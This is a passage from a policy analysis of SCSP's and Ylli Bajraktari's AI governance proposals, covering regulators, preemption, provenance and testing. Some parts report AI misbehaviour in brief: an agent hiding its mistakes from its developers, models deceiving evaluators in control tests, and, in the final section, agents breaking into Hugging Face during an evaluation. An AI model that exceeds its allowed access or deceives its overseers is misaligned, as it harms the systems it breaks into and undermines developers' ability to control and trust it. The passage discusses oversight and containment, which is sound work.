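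"Static" is also a little unfair, because the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, explains in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI could be a game changer for strengthening Europe's security* that legislators deliberately left room for targeted amendments.

The EU's list helps companies plan because they can read it before they build anything. Under SCSP's framework, the maker of the acne AI would have to guess the regulator's weights and thresholds, at least until the registry held enough similar cases to learn from. But a list can miss a new danger, or cover a harmless product because it belongs to a listed field. SCSP's approach suits a regulator with good judgment and plenty of time.

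SCSP's other objection is cost. In 2022 it called the European approach a gamble that might stifle innovation, and cited an estimate that a business could need $400,000 just to set up a quality management system. The figure came from a study for the European Commission, but SCSP took it from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

The law has also been difficult to implement. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow work on technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement authorities. These delays weaken the EU's claim to offer certainty, although SCSP's approach would also depend on agencies being ready. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), European commissioner Magnus Brunner defended the Act, saying it provides the "guardrails" that build trust. SCSP can't easily dismiss this argument, since it also holds that people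 adopt technology they trust.

### A central authority and required disclosure

SCSP became more open to cross-sector rules after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo*, published in June 2023, described how a new authority could either regulate AI directly or help sector regulators apply consistent standards. The authority could, for instance, stop two agencies from reaching opposite conclusions about similar products just because they had chosen different weights.

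SCSP considered three places for the authority:

- **A new independent agency** would build up expertise and could see across sectors. It would also cost the most to set up and might draw work away from the regulators who know each field.
- **An office inside an existing body**, such as the Department of Commerce or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would be quicker and cheaper, but the host's older priorities might distort its work.
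- **A unit in the Executive Office of the President** would be on more neutral ground, but it could not regulate directly or bind independent agencies.

The memo also compares staffing options. Permanent employees would have fewer conflicts of interest but would be expensive. Fellows from companies and universities would bring current knowledge but might take a competitor's secrets back to their employers. Outside contractors would cost less but might not have enough hours for difficult reviews. A federally funded research center would keep expertise close to government but would need legislation to settle its fees. SCSP didn't choose between these options. It worried that in several of them, sector regulators might rubber-stamp the central body's work.

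Later that year, SCSP recommended considering a central authority "over time" in *Governance of Generative AI*, a memo to the president and Congress. The authority would handle issues that cut across sectors and fill gaps between regulators, while existing agencies kept their work. SCSP amended its principle of modernizing regulators to include the idea.

In the same memo, SCSP also called on Congress to require companies to provide information about their commercial generative AI models and the data used to train them. As an example, it cited the Data Nutrition Project, which designs dataset labels modeled on food labels. This requirement would be a horizontal rule, and the EU AI Act contains a similar one for general-purpose models. SCSP also wanted to require online platforms to support content provenance, and it proposed an international forum on AI risk under the G20.

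These proposals show that SCSP was open to some cross-sector regulation. But it asked Congress only to "consider" the authority, while it recommended using existing regulators immediately.

### Where sector regulators fall short

In 2022 SCSP described Britain's approach as an alternative to the EU's that had not yet become law. Britain went on to rely on its existing regulators, which makes it a useful test of the sector approach. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and experts from industry, universities and civil society, supported that approach but found that many regulators lacked money, powers and technical expertise. The government had given regulators £10 million to develop their AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for its AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade.

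American regulators would face the same problem if they used SCSP's framework in full. Its appendix gives 53 examples of harm, and scoring eight factors for each would take 424 judgments before anyone assessed the benefits. SCSP admits that this could become cumbersome and lets regulators concentrate on the most important effects. Even a shortened review needs people who understand both AI and the field in question.

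Agencies need legal power as well as money. For decades, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a doctrine called Chevron deference. SCSP warned in 2023 that the courts were weakening the doctrine, and the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* explains that this may weaken AI regulation more than regulation in other areas, because courts had deferred most on technical questions in fast-changing fields. SCSP's advice to apply old laws to new technology is therefore harder to follow now than when SCSP first gave it. As a remedy, SCSP suggested that Congress write more precise laws.

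Other uses fall between agencies. The Tony Blair Institute found that educational technology had no regulator in Britain and that misinformation affected several sectors at once. The most capable general-purpose models are the hardest case. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists American laws that the government might use to oversee them, but many would help only partly or would probably face serious legal challenges.

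In June 2026 the US government, lacking suitable powers, took two leading models offline for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for options between inaction and a shutdown. A medical or financial regulator could hardly have provided those options.

Voluntary governance cannot reliably fill these gaps either. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), which discusses a new industry accord, argues that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. This agrees with SCSP's 2022 position that voluntary measures should accompany regulation, but it counts against using such measures where no regulator has authority.

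These objections suggest that the central authority mattered more to the plan than SCSP's cautious wording implied, but none of them refutes the case for letting medical regulators judge medical AI.

### State laws and federal preemption

Since 2025, the American debate has been more about whether states may regulate AI than about which federal agency should. That year, supporters of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, backed a provision in Congress to restrict state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

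SCSP had set out its position that January in *AI Governance*, a memo for the incoming president. The memo called for a "minimalist regulatory approach" and warned that proposed federal frameworks could stifle innovation. It praised the states as "laboratories for targeted AI governance" and added that preemption could stop overreach. It doesn't define overreach, but its praise for state experiments fits better with overriding particular state laws than with blocking all of them.

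SCSP had argued for national rules before, though for a different purpose. In 2023 it warned of a "patchwork" of state laws on AI-made media in elections and wanted Congress to prevent it by passing a federal law. Preemption without federal rules would remove the state laws and not replace them.

Bajraktari's view of preemption is less clear. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed keeping federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules while respecting their right to pass "prudent laws." He welcomed the plan, and NewsUSA's *White House Takes Action on AI* (2025) quotes him saying that it "reinforces and accelerates" the administration's strategy of American dominance in AI. His approval of a long plan doesn't prove that he supports every provision, and he has no known statement on the later preemption proposals.

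In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought a single national standard. The order also tied some federal funds to states' AI laws, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework. According to WLF (2026), a legal foundation's blog, preempting state AI laws would probably require a compromise between the parties.

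Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that differing state laws favor large companies, which can afford to comply with all of them. The Fortune article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), however, argues that fears of a patchwork of state laws have little to do with reality, because those laws increasingly work as national standards in practice. If that is right, companies face less confusion than Kratsios suggests, but a few states are setting policy for the whole country.

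SCSP has also become more critical of foreign rules. In the 2025 memo, it urged American officials to "push back" against rules that burden American companies more than other companies. It did not name the EU AI Act in that passage, but the Act is an obvious candidate.

The 2025 memo includes neither the central authority nor required disclosure about models and training data. SCSP still focused on highly consequential uses and again recommended the 2023 framework, which suggests that regulators had not widely adopted it. SCSP also proposed a national chief data officer and a child protection officer within the FTC, so it did not oppose new offices in general. It seems to have dropped the central authority without publicly rejecting it, at a time when the incoming administration wanted fewer rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, praised the White House's 2026 framework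 for recognizing that AI does not need a single regulator, much as SCSP had argued in 2022.

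## Testing, standards and the risks of the most capable models

Sector regulators are poorly placed to judge whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a virus or break into a power grid. For dangers like these, SCSP and Bajraktari have proposed voluntary codes, technical standards, more testing and an international forum.

### Which dangers get the attention

In its 2023 governance memo, SCSP expected generative AI to worsen disinformation, cyberattacks and biological risks. It said AI might also create new risks "such as algorithmic misalignment," in which systems pursue something other than what people intended. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a six-page memo for the incoming president, covers some of the same dangers with a different emphasis.

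| Danger | Governance memo, 2023 | AGI memo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | The most urgent threat, with three sets of proposals | One phrase about automated propaganda |
| Cyberattack | A brief mention, plus cyber surveillance as a topic for a G20 forum | Options for attacking hostile systems, and mandatory security standards for developers |
| Biological weapons | A brief mention, plus bioterrorism as a topic for the forum | An example of a threat that might justify attacking a rival's AI |
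| Misaligned systems | One clause and no proposal | Nothing |

The focus on disinformation made sense at the time because SCSP was looking 12 to 18 months ahead, and well over a billion people were due to vote in 2024. Bajraktari told the Washington AI Network that the elections gave China, Russia, North Korea and Iran a "once in a lifetime opportunity" to damage social cohesion.

The near absence of discussion about misaligned systems is harder to explain. AI safety can mean security, which is protection from spies, thieves and people who misuse a model. It can also mean control, which is making sure that an AI system does what its developers want. Control can fail without any outsider being involved, as when an agent hides its mistakes from its developers.

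SCSP writes mostly about security, although it did recommend spending on control in *Vision for Competitiveness*. In the AGI memo, it mentions controllable AI only once, when describing the goals of a research institute in Beijing. The think tank's interest in rivals probably explains the imbalance, but control matters for competition too, because an army gains little from an AI that it can't trust to follow orders.

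### A code and a standard for AI-made media

SCSP's most urgent proposal was a voluntary code of conduct for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or changed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would bring companies together to agree on the code before the 2024 elections. SCSP modeled the proposal on the voluntary safety commitments that seven leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

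NIST would have had no power to punish a company that broke the code. SCSP also wanted Congress to make one agency responsible for telling the public about synthetic media in federal elections. Bajraktari's favorite example was Taiwan, which he praised for telling voters which stories were fake.

In February 2024, technology companies announced something like the code, a coalition for election integrity. They made their promises at a security conference in Munich, not through NIST. Bajraktari mentioned the coalition on the podcast as one of the efforts against deepfakes.

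SCSP wanted the law to require platforms to support a provenance standard such as the one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under the C2PA standard, a camera or an AI program attaches a signed record of where a file came from, and editing software adds later changes to that record. A platform can then check the signature and show users the file's history. Congress would choose a federal body to monitor the platforms and enforce the rule.

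Bajraktari also supports C2PA, but he put less emphasis on making it mandatory. He told the Washington AI Network that people could not spot every fake unaided and needed a technical solution, and that it would be up to technology companies to adopt one. He may only have been describing the law as it stood, since Congress had not imposed SCSP's requirement. California passed a law in 2025 that would require large platforms to show provenance data from 2027.

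Provenance records work best for people who want to be believed, such as a newspaper that needs to show its photograph is real. A propagandist can use a model that attaches no record, or remove the record by taking a screenshot. A missing record proves little while so many genuine pictures have none. The podcast's host raised Representative Jay Obernolte's suggestion that identifying authentic material would be better than identifying AI-made material. Bajraktari answered "Could be," and returned to the need for technology that filters out the junk.

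### Chips for university laboratories

Bajraktari's clearest personal proposal on testing is for the government to buy advanced chips for universities. Researchers could then test models for safety and risk, he said, and establish "the right and left limits" of what they can do. He compared this to the Cold War, when the government equipped its own and university laboratories to work on the safety of nuclear weapons.

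He also wanted the government to buy the chips that American companies could no longer sell to China because of export controls. This would compensate the companies and supply the universities.

The plan would cost public money but place no duty on AI companies, which limits what it could achieve. With enough chips, a university can run open models such as Meta's Llama or train its own. But it can't examine a closed model in depth, or test an unreleased one at all, unless the developer cooperates. Bajraktari said academics need access to the leading models, but he attributed their lack of access mainly to a shortage of money and hardware.

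When he spoke, the government was already piloting a shared research cloud, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, but he thought its initial funding was too small. The 2025 AI Action Plan supported continuing the project. The government doesn't seem to have taken up his idea of buying the unsold chips.

### A G20 forum in which companies would vote

SCSP's most ambitious proposal was a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20 group of large economies. It would deal with criminal and terrorist uses of AI, serious social harms such as discrimination, and uses that infringe another state's sovereignty, such as foreign influence operations.

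The forum's members would agree on standards, and national regulators would then apply them under their own laws. SCSP ruled out a treaty because it doubted that the United States would ratify one. Instead, members would review one another's regulators, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering. The forum could not force a country to comply, but SCSP expected markets to apply some pressure, because investors would see a country that failed its review as a greater risk.

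Membership would extend beyond the G20 to any state with a company that had used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. SCSP gave the United Arab Emirates as an example. These companies would also be full voting members. States together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosted.

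The rules could strongly favor the United States. SCSP did not work through an example, but suppose 20 states and 30 companies joined, with 18 of the companies American, 8 Chinese and 4 from three other countries. Each company would have one vote, and the states would have 60 in total. If the 15 states without a qualifying company took one vote each, the other five would divide the remaining 45 in proportion to their companies, giving the United States 27 and China 12. With their companies included, the American side would have 45 of the 90 votes and the Chinese side 20.

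American companies would not always vote with their government, but China would still have had little reason to accept these rules. This is a serious flaw because SCSP wanted China in the forum, partly to stop it from uniting other countries around its own rules.

The companies' votes are also awkward because they would have let companies help write the standards for their own products, even with the safeguards SCSP proposed. SCSP worried enough about corporate influence to want governments to pay most of the budget, and it suggested advisory committees of academics and civil society groups.

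SCSP hoped that Britain's AI safety summit would create the G20 forum. The November 2023 summit produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed, but no such forum seems to have followed. The testing institutes that Britain and the United States announced around the same time had more practical effect.

### General intelligence and testing before release

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced models. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). During this period, SCSP focused mostly on reaching artificial general intelligence before China.

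This was a change of emphasis from SCSP's 2023 report *Generative AI*, which had made avoiding "a destabilizing AI arms race" one of two objectives for the United States. SCSP wanted shared rules and "enforceable consequences" for AI weapons, but also warned the country not to be "paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk."

*Vision for Competitiveness* followed in May 2024. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it with *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on AGI and national security, published a month later. The comparison suggests that mainstream policy circles in Washington were already moving toward Aschenbrenner's views.

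By January 2025 SCSP was asking for several AGI programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, including a computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general. It wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had turned against the United States. It also wanted the officials who work to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons to cover AGI. SCSP expected "the next level of AGI" that year, but its scale had several levels of AGI, so the forecast was milder than it sounds.

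SCSP wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers to prevent theft, sabotage and unauthorized access. The memo does not discuss the AI Safety Institute or testing models before release. An SCSP adviser presented these ideas in SCSP's *AGI with PJ Maykish*, so the details are best attributed to SCSP rather than to Bajraktari. He probably shared the memo's urgency, since it cites his September 2024 *Foreign Policy* article, "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency is Coming."

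In *Winning the AI Race*, his July 2025 newsletter on the AI Action Plan, Bajraktari came closer to supporting tests of advanced models. He described the plan's new testing frameworks, its research on control, and its red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and wrote that the administration's approach "aligns closely" with SCSP's recommendations.

His general approval of the plan is weak evidence of his views on testing, and he did not ask for compulsory tests before release. In its submission to the White House, which he quoted, SCSP wrote that the plan should ultimately lead to "prosperous and secure" AGI. He called that goal necessary and warned against "throttling innovation" while protecting national security.

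The government has since expanded its testing. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the agreements as part of a change of course at the White House.

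These tests mainly serve security. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an evaluator gives it hacking tasks and measures how well it does. To test control, the evaluator checks whether the model breaks its instructions or deceives people when it seems able to get away with it. A model too weak to be a dangerous hacker could still fail the control test.

The agreements also rely on companies to make improvements voluntarily, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models. That seems compatible with SCSP's preference for voluntary measures, but Bajraktari's newsletter predates the order by almost a year, so it doesn't show what he thinks of it.

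### Which proposals fit the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had used them in a regulated sector. SCSP made its proposals before the incident, so they are evidence of what its tools could have done, but not of how Bajraktari reacted.

The synthetic media code and the provenance standard would have been irrelevant, because the danger didn't come from fake media. The G20 forum might eventually have agreed on rules for containing agents during tests. But SCSP designed the forum for misuse, social harm and conflicts between states, and a company losing control of its own agents doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

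University testing could have helped if OpenAI had given researchers the model early enough for them to notice how its agents behaved. It could also have added to the risk, because the break-in happened during a test and a university laboratory with new chips might be worse at containing agents than a leading AI company.

Government testing before release has a similar gap. Officials can learn from the tests that a model is capable of such an attack, and the company may respond by adding safeguards before the public gets access. But the tests don't control what the company does with the model internally in the meantime.

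The mandatory cybersecurity standards from the AGI memo come closest. SCSP meant them to keep intruders out, but some of the same precautions also help contain agents, which is what OpenAI needed to do. Developers can isolate the test network, limit which passwords and tools an agent can reach, and have people watch the logs. Someone would still have to write these requirements and inspect the laboratories, which the central authority that SCSP suggested in 2023 could have done.
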